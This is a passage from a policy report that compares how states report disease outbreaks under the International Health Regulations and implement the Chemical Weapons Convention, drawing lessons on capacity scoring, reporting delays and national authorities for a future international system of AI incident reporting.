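In November 2021, South Africa did nearly everything the Regulations require of a state. Scientists there noticed an unusual variant of the COVID-19 virus with many mutations, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November. The earliest confirmed infection known at that time had been detected in a sample taken on 9 November. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November.

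By then, other governments had begun to penalise the region with travel restrictions. On 25 November, the day South African officials and scientists announced the variant to the public, Britain said it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa. European Union member states and the United States introduced restrictions within days, although WHO had advised against hasty travel measures. The American ban covered eight countries, most of which had not yet confirmed a case of Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

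Omicron had already left southern Africa when governments imposed their travel bans. Dutch authorities found it in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. Governments could still defend the bans because they knew very little about how dangerous Omicron was, and even a short delay might let them give more people booster vaccinations. Britain removed all the African countries from its travel list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December. Meanwhile, South Africa's tourism businesses had lost much of their summer season.

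There is little direct evidence that such treatment discourages the next report, although it seems obvious that it would. A third of focal points in the 2019 survey named tourism or trade as a concern, and one official told the interviewers that all public health emergencies are political. These answers show that officials think about the consequences of reporting, but not that any particular government kept quiet because of them. The bans did not stop South African scientists from reporting two new forms of Omicron, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022.

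Hiding a variant may be unusually hard in South Africa, though. Its sequencing network included university scientists who published results quickly, and the government would have had to stop them. It would be more worrying if a government elsewhere saw the travel bans and decided to delay its next report. WHO's records would probably not reveal such a decision.

A government weighing the consequences of reporting an event also has to consider the consequences of staying silent. If South Africa had not reported Omicron, European laboratories would probably have identified it within days or weeks, and the travel bans might have followed anyway. South Africa would then have delayed its losses only briefly, with the added embarrassment of concealment. Governments are more tempted to stay silent when nobody else is likely to discover the event. Fear of the consequences may therefore be a bigger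 obstacle to reporting AI incidents than to reporting a virus that anyone with a sequencing machine can find.

Early reporting can also bring help. Rwanda confirmed its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola that often kills more than half of the people it infects, on 27 September 2024. Doses of an experimental vaccine arrived on 5 October, and vaccination of health workers started the next day. The outbreak caused 66 cases and 15 deaths, an unusually low death rate for Marburg, though good intensive care probably explains much of that. Reporting also had drawbacks for Rwanda, as the United States advised its citizens to reconsider travel there and began screening arrivals, which the African Union's health agency criticised.

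In the podcast, Halabi suggested treating the two problems separately. Financial support, which WHO could arrange but not fund alone, would help states that are unable to report. For unwilling states, he raised the idea of an international commitment to protect those that report candidly from the financial consequences, but he doubted it was politically feasible. The Omicron bans support his doubt, since the governments that would have to make this commitment include those that closed their borders.

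### Guinea reports Marburg, Tanzania denies it

Guinea is one of the poorest countries in the world, but in 2021 it notified WHO of a Marburg case three days after a laboratory first detected the virus. A man in Guéckédou, a remote prefecture in the south-east, fell ill on 25 July and died on 2 August. A laboratory in the prefecture found the virus the next day, the national laboratory in the capital confirmed it on 5 August, and the health ministry notified WHO on 6 August. Health workers followed more than 170 of the man's contacts and found no other cases.

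The West African Ebola epidemic had started in Guéckédou, Guinea, and the area had staff and a laboratory prepared for this kind of virus. Guinea had low capacity for many health tasks, but perhaps not for this one. Halabi similarly noticed in the interviews that countries that had recently dealt with a reportable event seemed prepared and willing to engage, while some that had never reported anything doubted that they could. He also described very poor countries where the focal point might be reachable only through a shared mobile phone.

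On 10 January 2025, WHO received what it called reliable reports from sources in Tanzania about suspected Marburg cases in Kagera, a region in the country's north-west. On 14 January it announced nine suspected cases, eight of them fatal. Tanzania's health minister replied that the suspected patients had tested negative for Marburg. On 20 January, President Samia Suluhu Hassan, appearing with WHO's Director-General, confirmed a case. The outbreak ended in March with two confirmed and eight probable cases, all of them fatal.

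The denial may have been honest. A test can miss an infection if staff take the sample too early or store it badly, and an official who has only negative results can reasonably say so. But Tanzania already had a reputation for withholding information. In September 2019, WHO made a rare public complaint that the country had not shared clinical details or test results for people suspected of having Ebola. In 2020, under a previous president, Tanzania stopped publishing COVID-19 case numbers for more than a year. Other governments therefore had reason to doubt the minister's statement, even if it was accurate.

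Tanzania also had the means to recognise Marburg, because it had dealt with an outbreak in the same region in 2023. The case therefore looks more like a problem of will, or of caution among leaders, than of capacity, though nothing in the public record proves this. The backup worked better than in Wuhan. WHO had local sources and published what it knew, and the government confirmed the outbreak ten days after WHO first heard of it. An international AI body would need similar contacts in countries where it may have no office and where few people can recognise an AI failure.

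### What the 2021 review committee recommended

While the Independent Panel examined the pandemic as a whole, a separate expert committee reviewed how the Regulations had worked. Its findings, in WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021), shifted attention from focal points to governments. Earlier committees had mainly asked states to give focal points more staff and authority, but this one found that people had placed too much emphasis on them, as if they could solve every problem under the Regulations. The focal point handles communication, while the government is responsible for deciding whether to notify WHO and what to share.

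The committee wanted governments to identify a responsible authority for the Regulations, and WHO to develop a way to hold that authority accountable. It also recommended that WHO monitor whether states met their duties to share information and answer verification requests, and report the results to the World Health Assembly every year. Nobody was doing this. WHO did not even have the contact details of the responsible authorities, according to Katrina Litam, the WHO official who hosted the podcast.

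Wilson was not entirely convinced. Ministers and senior officials change often, he said, and many have never heard of the Regulations, so in a crisis they would probably turn to the focal point anyway. He thought the focal point, or the agency housing it, should take responsibility for the whole task. Halabi replied that under the existing text nobody could hold a focal point accountable for decisions that belong to the government, and that the duties should rest more firmly with politically responsible officials. He added that the Regulations gave one state no meaningful way to allege that another had failed to communicate.

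Both have a point, and the disagreement matters more in a small state. Wilson is right that only a few people tend to know the rules, and in a poor country perhaps only one. But if that person lacks permission to write to WHO, holding the office responsible for late reports would punish someone who could not have prevented them. A fair system has to hold whoever withheld the permission accountable.

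### The National IHR Authority and the 2024 amendments

After the pandemic, governments made more than 300 submissions on revising the Regulations. On 1 June 2024 they adopted a much smaller set of changes by consensus, and these took effect on 19 September 2025. Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO's International Health Regulations*, which summarises an article by the lawyers Cédric Aperce and Roojin Habibi, describes the changes as a response to common barriers, including weak cooperation between sectors and limited access to information systems.

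The most relevant change for focal points is a new office, the National IHR Authority, defined in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). It coordinates how the state carries out the Regulations at home, while the focal point still communicates with WHO. A state may give these jobs to one body or two, and must adjust its laws or administrative arrangements where necessary.

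The new authority could help the many focal points that need clearance from other ministries. If it has a mandate across government, it could agree with those ministries in advance which events the focal point may report without clearance. However, the amendments do not require such an agreement or give the focal point a right to notify WHO without clearance. In a government that wants to control bad news, the authority could easily become another office that must approve notifications.

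The option of a single body is sensible for a state where one person does the work, but it may change little except the title. A full list of designated authorities will not prove much either, since nearly every state had a focal point long before the pandemic and many of those offices still needed permission to report.

The amendments also created a committee of states to support implementation, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The committee was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The draft terms of reference for that meeting describe a forum for learning, exchanging good practice and collaborating. The proposed subjects include where the responsible authorities sit within government and which legal instruments empower them, so states would finally have a regular place to discuss clearance. This falls well short of the yearly report on compliance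 that the review committee had wanted.

There is also disagreement about whom the new bodies should supervise. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO: Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, argued that the drafts would weaken governments' oversight of implementation and make WHO's own staff less accountable. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Their concern is nearly the opposite of the Independent Panel's, which was that the rules held WHO back. Weaker oversight could also reduce reporting, because governments that feel they have little control over an international body may be less willing to send it sensitive news.

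The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, citing national sovereignty, and a small number of other states, including Italy, also rejected them. The older text still applies to these states, so they have no duty to name a National IHR Authority. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

American focal point staff always had adequate resources, so the rejection is weak evidence about their ability to report an outbreak. It is a worse sign for an AI treaty, because the United States, whose companies hold much of the evidence about AI incidents, declined even modest changes to a health agreement it had followed for almost two decades. A binding duty to notify an international body of failures in American AI systems would be a considerably larger commitment.

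## What capacity scores measure and whether they predict reporting

Wealth and technical skill do not reliably predict which states will report. Guinea reported Marburg virus within days despite its poverty, while in Wuhan officials acted more slowly than the laboratories. WHO and others have tried to measure readiness more directly by scoring each state on a list of capacities, and several organisations now publish similar scores for AI. If such scores predicted reporting, donors could use them to decide which national AI authorities to help first.

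### How states score themselves

Every party to the International Health Regulations must complete a yearly questionnaire called SPAR. The current version, WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2021), has 35 indicators in 15 groups, such as laboratories, surveillance and staff. For each indicator, officials choose a level from 1 to 5, and they may choose a level only if the state also meets the conditions of the levels below it. Each level is worth 20%, so a state that chooses level 1 throughout scores 20%, although level 1 often means having almost nothing in place.

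The focal point or another designated officer submits the answers. Some states prepare them carefully. In February 2026, for example, Angola held a two-day workshop where officials from several sectors checked the report with WHO's help, according to WHO's *Angola strengthens health security with advances in compliance with International Health Regulations*. But WHO also accepts a report compiled by one official alone, who may work in the office being assessed.

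One of the 35 indicators covers the focal point itself:

| Level | Score | What the focal point looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | One person who knows the job but lacks the authority and resources to do it |
| 2 | 40% | A centre that WHO can always reach, without adequate arrangements for dealing with the rest of government |
| 3 | 60% | A centre with a clear mandate and enough resources, but too little cooperation from other sectors to gather information or get clearance |
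| 4 | 80% | A centre with enough authority to reach the information and decision-makers it needs |
| 5 | 100% | A well-equipped and trained centre that the state regularly tests and improves |

A score of 60% can describe an office that can be reached at any hour but can't get permission to notify. For reporting, the step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters more than any other, but it barely changes a national average. Two further indicators cover surveillance, one for the early warning system and one for how officials verify and investigate events. None of the 35 indicators records whether the state notified WHO of an actual event, or how fast it answered a question.

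In WHO's results for 2024, the global average and the average for the Americas were both 64%. WHO's European region averaged 74%, and its South-East Asia, Western Pacific and Eastern Mediterranean regions each averaged 66%. WHO (2025) put the African average at 51% when it announced Ethiopia's result of 69%. The United Arab Emirates gave itself 97%, Canada 96% and China 94%. The indicators behind China's score don't measure whether city officials are afraid to pass on bad news.

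A focal point can score well above related capacities. In 2024 Cameroon gave its focal point 60% and its legal instruments 20%. This is odd because a focal point needs a clear legal mandate to reach 60%, while 20% for legal instruments means the country has not yet identified its relevant laws. Ukraine gave its focal point 80% but its coordination between sectors 40%. Both pairs of scores could be accurate, but they suggest that officials sometimes grade the focal point more generously than the system it depends on.

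Improving laboratories and staffing costs more than improving a contact list. *Temporal trends in African healthcare system capacities* (Sharma, Mahajan and Aalinkeel, 2026) groups the SPAR indicators of 54 African states. In 2023 these states averaged 63% for detection, which covers laboratories and surveillance, compared with 72% worldwide. They averaged 55% for the group that includes staff, money, laws and coordination, and the nine states of Middle Africa averaged 44%. African scores for emergency response rose from 38% in 2018 to 60% in 2023, but WHO changed the questionnaire in 2021, so some of the rise may come from different questions.

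### What outside evaluators find

The Joint External Evaluation, or JEE, is meant to correct for states' tendency to overrate themselves. WHO introduced it in 2016, after a committee reviewing the Regulations recommended adding outside experts to self-assessment. A state volunteers, its officials draft scores on a similar five-level scale, and a visiting team reviews the evidence with them and agrees on final scores. WHO publishes the report. Because the state helps set its own scores, a JEE is not an independent audit, but it is much more rigorous than the descriptions of their own laws that states send to the OPCW.

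*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares states' self-assessments with their joint evaluations. It uses 108 cases from 93 states in which both assessments were completed in the same year between 2016 and 2023, and matches indicators that measured the same thing. On average, states' self-assessment scores were 13 points higher than their joint evaluation scores, or about two thirds of a level.

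The gap was 17 points in lower-middle-income countries and about 11 points in both low-income and high-income countries, so the poorest states did not inflate their scores most. Agreement was closest among states with very low or very high scores, partly because scores near either end of the scale have less room to differ.

The gap also shrank, from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, attribute much of this to clearer definitions and better alignment between the two tools. That is plausible, but officials who prepare both assessments in the same year may also carry scores over from one to the other. The researchers compared averages and did not calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, so large errors in both directions could still cancel out to give a small average gap.

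In 2022–2023, states' ratings of themselves no longer differed significantly from the joint evaluations on 25 of the 28 matched indicators. The three exceptions were focal point functions and two indicators on infections in hospitals. Over the whole period, states had rated their focal points higher than the joint evaluations did. The focal point result matters most for an AI network, because the score that should bear most directly on reporting is among the least reliable. Only 22 evaluations took place in 2022–2023, so the study may have missed differences in other indicators.

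### Having a capacity and using it

Both tools mostly establish whether a capacity exists. WHO relies on simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies to learn whether the capacity works. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* makes this distinction for the Eastern Mediterranean.

Data from the Western Pacific allow a rough comparison of capacity scores with reporting in exercises. According to *Progress on International Health Regulations core capacities in the Western Pacific Region*, the region's average SPAR score was 72% in 2022 and 66% in both 2023 and 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of offices that notified WHO in the region's yearly exercise fell from 91% to 57%. The organisers had switched to a less familiar kind of event, which probably explains most of the fall, but real events are often unfamiliar too.

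WHO could run a much better test by checking whether states with higher focal point scores answer its requests to verify events sooner, and whether joint evaluations predict this better than the states' own scores. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that WHO sent states 255 such requests in 2025 and that they answered 61% within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO's report does not explain what happened to the other hundred or so. WHO also holds the SPAR scores of the 191 states that filed for 2025. No published study appears to have made these comparisons.

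### Scores and deaths from COVID-19

Researchers have mostly tested whether the scores predict how badly a country suffered in the pandemic, rather than whether they predict reporting. Many used the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University first published in 2019. Its researchers scored 195 countries from public documents, drawing partly on the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had very high death tolls.

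In an early study, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) reported that neither the index nor JEE scores correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Some other early analyses found more recorded cases and deaths in countries with higher scores. *Advancing IHR capacities in the DRC* notes that rich countries with high SPAR scores had serious trouble with coordination, supplies and public communication.

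Better detection alone can produce this perverse result. Suppose COVID-19 killed 1,000 people in each of two countries of the same size. One has enough laboratories to confirm 800 of the deaths, and the other confirms 100. The first country reports eight times as many deaths because it is better prepared. Age also makes better-prepared countries look worse, because the disease was far more dangerous to old people and the countries with the best laboratories tend to have the oldest populations.

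Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to remove both distortions in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) and adjusted them for each country's age structure. After these corrections, higher scores were associated with lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped design the index and had hoped for this result, which calls for some caution, but their method is sensible.

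Studies that make these corrections still disagree. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) also adjusted for missed infections and deaths, and for age, in 177 countries, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or death rates among the infected. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of infections. The two teams measured different outcomes, so both could be right. For example, a country might score well and detect the virus early but fail to persuade people to stay at home.

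Even a strong link between capacity scores and mortality would not show that high-scoring states report sooner. A death toll depends on hospitals, politics, the population's age and luck, and a state can notify WHO within hours and still lose many people.

The detection problem does carry over to AI. A new authority that did its job well would immediately raise its country's incident count. A minister who read that count as a measure of how dangerous the country's AI systems are would have reason to regret setting up the office. Anyone who publishes national counts should also publish how hard each country looked for incidents.

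### Timing real events with 7-1-7

*7-1-7* (Frieden, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging countries by how fast they deal with real outbreaks. The target allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it starts, one day to notify public health authorities, and another seven to complete a set of early actions. These include laboratory confirmation, treatment and infection control, and informing the public.

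The one-day target in 7-1-7 is for notifying domestic authorities. An outbreak can meet it without WHO ever hearing of it, so 7-1-7 measures how long the early steps of a report take, before a country decides whether to tell anyone abroad.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Target | Median | Events that met the target |
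|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 54% |
| Notification at home | 1 day | 0 days | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 49% |
| All three | | | 27% |

Notification was the quickest stage. The typical event reached the authorities on the day someone detected it, but the slowest took 24 days. About 60% of the obstacles to detection that the researchers identified arose in clinics and hospitals, for example when staff did not suspect an unusual disease. Obstacles to notification arose most often in district and provincial offices. Funding only the national focal point would have left most obstacles of both kinds in place.

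Forty-one events in five countries is a small sample, and it leaves out undetected outbreaks. Starting dates are also uncertain because officials usually have to reconstruct the first case weeks later.

Even so, this kind of measure has a great advantage over SPAR, because each missed target leads to a question about a specific delay. For example, an official might record that a sample waited nine days for transport, which nobody could learn from a laboratory score of 60%. In 2023 WHO included 7-1-7 in its guidance on reviewing ongoing outbreaks.

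### What the AI measures cover

The best-known measures of AI readiness serve purposes other than incident reporting. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess their laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure against its principles for ethical AI. It produces a report on each country but does not rank them. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, scores how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund's index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, mainly to judge how economies will adapt to AI.

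Three others are closer to the subject. The Global Index on Responsible AI assesses how far countries protect human rights from AI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs a cybersecurity index. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, worked with Chinese and British researchers on *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which has criteria specifically for incident reporting. The table compares what each measures with the three tasks of an AI focal point: receiving incident reports, judging them and passing them on.

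| Measure | Receiving | Judging | Passing on | Result for poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessment | No score | No score | No score | Country reports only |
| Oxford Insights index | No | No | No | Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest regional average in 2024 |
| IMF preparedness index | No | No | No | Low-income states at about a third of the maximum, advanced economies at about two thirds |
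| Global Index on Responsible AI | Not among its main findings | Not among its main findings | Not among its main findings | Africa 22 out of 100, world 35 |
| ITU cybersecurity index | Cyber incidents only | No | Cyber cooperation in general | Next results due in late 2027 |
| World Internet Conference | Yes | Only through records of handled cases | Yes | Three lower-income countries, well below rich ones overall |

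A country can score well on the Global Index on Responsible AI without requiring anyone to report AI incidents. The index's second edition compares 135 countries, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Nigeria has the highest score in Africa, 46, slightly above Singapore and China. Chile has 62 and ranks fourteenth in the world. Yet both Nigeria and Chile are among the eight jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report AI incidents. The index measures commitments on human rights, and a government can make many of those without appointing anyone to receive incident reports from places such as hospitals.

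The index is more useful for showing the gap between policy and practice. In the Global South, researchers found evidence of implementation for only 45% of active policies, and 78% of the policies were non-binding. An authority that such a policy creates may do little in practice.

ITU's index is useful here for its method. According to *Invitación a participar en la sexta edición del Índice de Ciberseguridad Global* (ITU, 2026), a national coordinator answers a questionnaire and supplies documents or links as evidence. ITU's team checks the evidence, and the coordinator then has two weeks to approve or dispute the result. When a country does not respond, ITU fills in the questionnaire from public sources. This method is cheaper than a JEE, and its scores are harder to inflate than SPAR scores. It would suit an AI network fairly well, though documents can't show whether an official would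 use the powers they describe.

The World Internet Conference's researchers went furthest towards measuring actual reporting. They looked for six facts about each of 24 countries:

- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report
- coverage of near misses
- formal arrangements for sharing reports
- official records of specific incidents that an authority has received or handled
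- an official response to incidents in public databases.

To reach the top two of five tiers, a country must have a channel, a legal duty and a public record of a real case. About a quarter of the 24 countries had done so by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had similarly stable arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, whereas more than half took part steadily in international bodies and standards work.

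Requiring a real case is a clear improvement on SPAR, but it has drawbacks for small states. A country with few AI systems may have had no serious incident to handle, and one that handled a case confidently but in private would get no credit. Yet a country can reach the middle tier with a web form that nobody reads. The criteria also check whether an authority dealt with an incident, but not whether it judged the incident correctly.

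The sample provides almost no evidence about the weakest authorities. Its only lower-middle-income and low-income countries are Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and India has a large national cyber response team. As a group, the three scored about the same overall as the upper-middle-income countries. Expecting the same of Chad or Timor-Leste would be rash, and the researchers warn against extending their findings to other countries.

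### An illustration of 7-1-7 for AI incidents

An AI network could time real cases as 7-1-7 does. The targets below are the author's illustration. No organisation has adopted them, and they would need testing.

| Stage | Target | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suspects that AI contributed | 7 days | First known harm, or first near miss |
| The national authority receives a report | 1 day | First suspicion |
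| The authority sends a first message abroad, if one is needed | 2 days | Receipt of the report |
| Early actions are complete | 7 days | Receipt of the report |

An office with two analysts could manage the early actions. The deployer stops using the system or adds a human check, and preserves its records. The authority warns other users in the country, sends the provider specific questions, and writes down why it did or did not alert anyone abroad.

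The deadline for sending the message abroad runs from the report's arrival, because counting from the end of the assessment would allow the long delays that Article 6 of the health regulations permits. The office would also record separately how long it waits for the provider's answers and for clearance from its own government.

Suppose the hospital's triage tool first ranks a sepsis patient too low on 3 June. A doctor suspects the software on 17 June, and the hospital reports it the next day. The analysts have a message to foreign authorities ready on 19 June, but the minister's office does not approve it until 29 June. The provider has still not answered by 2 July.

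| Delay | Time taken | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First harm to suspicion | 14 days, twice the target | Teach hospital staff to consider the software |
| Suspicion to report | 1 day, on target | None needed |
| Waiting for clearance | 10 days | A standing permission to send first warnings |
| Waiting for the provider | At least 13 days, if the analysts wrote on 19 June | A legal duty to answer, or help from the provider's home regulator |

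This office might get a respectable capacity score, since it has a channel, trained staff and a hospital that reports promptly. The dates show that more analysts or a better reporting form would not have got the warning out sooner. They also make it harder for a government to blame a delay in the minister's office on a lack of staff.

These targets would not suit slow harms. A scoring system may wrongly reject loan applicants for a year before anyone could reasonably notice a pattern, and every such case would miss a seven-day target. It would be fairer to count from the first credible complaint. An official who wants to meet the targets can also decide that suspicion began the day before the report, so an outside reviewer should occasionally compare the dates with the hospital's emails.

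The small number of incidents would also be a problem in a small country. An office that handles three a year can't produce a meaningful percentage, and one slow case would distort its average. It could pool cases from several years, or add results from exercises and simple contact tests. A state with no recorded cases should have a blank in the table, because a perfect score would reward an office for not answering calls.

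## National implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention

A state has to create a national office and give it legal powers before anyone can measure how fast the office works. The OPCW reports each year on the progress of each party to the CWC in doing this. Almost all have named an office, but 28 years after the treaty took effect, a third still lack the full set of laws the office needs.

### What Article VII requires

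The CWC binds governments, but a government may not be the one making or buying the chemicals. Article VII therefore requires each state to turn the treaty into domestic law. The state must:

- ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, with criminal penalties
- apply the same criminal law to its own citizens abroad
- cooperate with other parties and give them legal assistance
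- designate or establish a National Authority
- tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

For example, if an ink factory buys thiodiglycol, a solvent that can also be made into mustard gas, the National Authority has to know that the factory exists and get figures from it on how much it imported and used. If the amounts exceed the treaty's thresholds, they go into a declaration on the past year, due at the end of March. Another declaration, due in the autumn, covers what the state's plants expect to do next year. If the OPCW picks the factory for an inspection, the authority has to make sure that inspectors can get in and that the staff cooperate.

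The national authority usually has to campaign for the law that lets it make these demands. The OPCW expects it to help prepare the bill, consult ministries and get the bill onto the legislative agenda. A junior office may find this much harder than filling in declarations.

In 2013 the parties agreed on a checklist of seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor plants it must declare:

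1. definitions of the treaty's main terms
2. controls on toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports of the chemicals that the treaty lists
3. bans on the activities that the treaty prohibits
4. penalties for breaking those bans
5. application of the criminal law to citizens abroad
6. a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations
7. a National Authority.

States with declarable plants need further measures, including powers to collect production figures and admit inspectors, and rules to protect confidential information.

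### Where states stood in July 2025

As of 31 July 2025, all 193 parties except Somalia had a National Authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 166 parties had some implementing legislation, and in 130 of these it covered all seven initial measures. The remaining 27 parties either had no such legislation or had not reported any to the OPCW.

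| Region | Parties | All initial measures | Some | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 (48%) | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 (68%) | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 (55%) | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 (90%) | 3 | 0 |

Well over half of the parties with no reported legislation are in Africa, but poverty explains only part of the pattern. Burundi, Liberia and Mali have reported complete legislation, while the Bahamas has reported none and Iceland has only part of it. Guinea told WHO about its Marburg case within days but has no reported law on chemical weapons.

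The three African countries discussed earlier also rank in opposite orders on chemical weapons and AI. South Africa has complete legislation on chemical weapons, Nigeria has some and Kenya has none, whereas Kenya's plans for AI incident reporting go furthest and South Africa has no proposal for an AI authority. A state's record under one treaty is evidently a poor predictor of what it will do on another subject.

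The states with the least legislation were also the least likely to reply to the OPCW. When it asked every party for an update in March 2025, only nine of the 27 parties without reported legislation replied (33%), compared with 127 of the other 166 (77%). A year earlier, 14 of the 29 parties then without legislation had replied, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2024). This supports the suspicion that the 75 states missing from the 2019 survey of health focal points were weaker than those that answered.

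When a state does not reply, the OPCW generally leaves that state's status unchanged. The Comoros, Kiribati and Niue all count as covering every initial measure, although their last updates date from 2010 or 2011, before the checklist existed. Their laws may well be adequate, but the figure of 130 includes some old information.

### Progress since the 2003 action plan

In October 2003 the parties agreed on an action plan to improve national implementation. By then, about 60% of them had told the OPCW about their measures, and about a third had reported laws covering all key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). Further decisions between 2004 and 2009 asked parties to help one another. The OPCW has used its current checklist since 2013, which makes the later figures easier to compare.

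| Parties with | 2013 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any implementing legislation | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| All initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No reported legislation | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Texts of some or all laws supplied to the OPCW | 130 | 157 | 159 |

The share of parties with complete legislation rose from about a third in 2003 to 57% in 2013 and 67% in 2025. Progress seems to have slowed, as one would expect if the easier cases came first, but the gain from 2003 to 2013 is uncertain because the criteria changed.

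Among other help, the OPCW provides model legal provisions that governments can adapt, and its lawyers check drafts clause by clause. In the year to July 2025, they reviewed texts from six states. In follow-up meetings for Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe, officials from each country went through the comments and agreed on next steps.

A mentoring programme pairs an effective National Authority with one that needs support, and the two exchange visits. The pairs that year were India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. For states close to adopting a law, the Influential Visitors Programme brings decision makers to the OPCW's headquarters. The Marshall Islands sent a delegation in July 2025 that included three members of parliament, who discussed their bill and presented a plan for passing it. In April 2025 the OPCW held a conference for African states without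 complete legislation. Delegates from 23 states used role play to practise arguing for a law, including scenarios about prosecuting offences under the treaty.

### Whether the help worked

The help probably contributed to the progress, but it is unclear how much, because no one has compared states that received help with similar states that did not. The OPCW reviews drafts when a state asks, and it invites influential visitors when a bill is in its final stages, so many of these states might have passed a law anyway. Some of the progress may well be due to UN Security Council Resolution 1540 rather than the action plan. The resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to have laws that keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

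Some of the recorded progress may also come from better reporting. Samoa moved from partial to complete legislation in the 2025 count, and the OPCW says closer contact with Pacific states contributed to Samoa sending the update. Such help with reporting is useful, but it is easier to provide than help with passing legislation.

The OPCW's list of reasons for delay suggests that legal advice has limits. Only a few countries say they lack the expertise to draft a law. Others treat the law as a low priority, cannot get the relevant ministries to agree, or have to explain the treaty again after an election. A visit to The Hague might persuade a few members of parliament, but they can still lose their seats. In several countries, staff change so often that nobody follows the bill through.

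Progress on the last cases has been very slow. Between 2013 and 2025 the number of parties with complete legislation rose by 23, or about two a year. At that rate the remaining 63 would need about 33 years, and they are presumably harder cases. Of the 27 parties with no reported legislation, 25 have told the OPCW that a draft exists, but not all of these drafts are advancing. Equatorial Guinea, a party since 1997, is still listed as having a draft under consideration, but its last update was in 2007. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have given up on earlier drafts and plan to start again. The other two parties, Eritrea and Papua New Guinea, had no known draft.

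National laws also need to be kept up to date. In June 2020, the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals grew to include the Novichok nerve agents. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change was in force in the national law of only 82 parties, 13 of them in Africa. In some of these, the change took effect automatically because national law refers directly to the treaty's list. An AI reporting law could likewise refer to an international list of reportable incidents, since AI systems will change much faster than nerve agents have.

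### Late and missing declarations

Annual declarations are a better test of whether an authority works than the existence of a law. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) covers declarations on 2023 activities, which were due on 30 March 2024. Of the 88 states that declared plants or activities, 68 (77%) were on time. Ten of the other 20 were more than 30 days late. The OPCW counts a whole submission as punctual if the state declared at least one category before the deadline, so 77% slightly overstates the share that were fully on time.

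States have become more punctual over the long term. The number declaring late reached 48 for activities in 2003 and was still 39 for 2012, but fell to a low of eight for 2018. It jumped to 28 for 2019, because declarations for that year were due as COVID-19 was closing offices, and has stayed between 15 and 22 since. States are more punctual with declarations about the coming year. For 2025, 37 of the 39 states with plants handling the less restricted listed chemicals met the deadline. Most of these states have a sizeable chemical industry and, presumably, an authority that has made such declarations many times.

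Some national authorities file their declarations on time without the laws they are supposed to have. Kenya has no reported implementing legislation, yet it filed its 2023 declaration three days early. Ethiopia and Bangladesh were also on time, while Ireland warned the OPCW that it expected difficulties. A competent official can evidently do a fair amount without legal powers if companies cooperate voluntarily.

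Declaration deadlines expose only some missing reports. Another 14 states told the OPCW that they had nothing to declare, but the treaty does not require such a message, and 91 parties sent nothing. Most of them probably had nothing to declare. The OPCW could identify only eight that had declared activities for the previous year and then sent nothing, and it wrote to them. It also knew that Tonga had never filed the initial declaration required of every party. If a new plant opened in a state that had never declared one, and the national authority failed to notice it, the lack of a declaration would not alert the OPCW.

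### Declarations that do not match

The OPCW can sometimes check one state's figures against another's. When a company exports a listed chemical, the exporting and importing states should both declare the transfer, and the quantities should match. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the declaration threshold for the two less restricted groups of chemicals. The two states' declarations disagreed for 567 of these transfers (70%), and the discrepancies involved 89 states.

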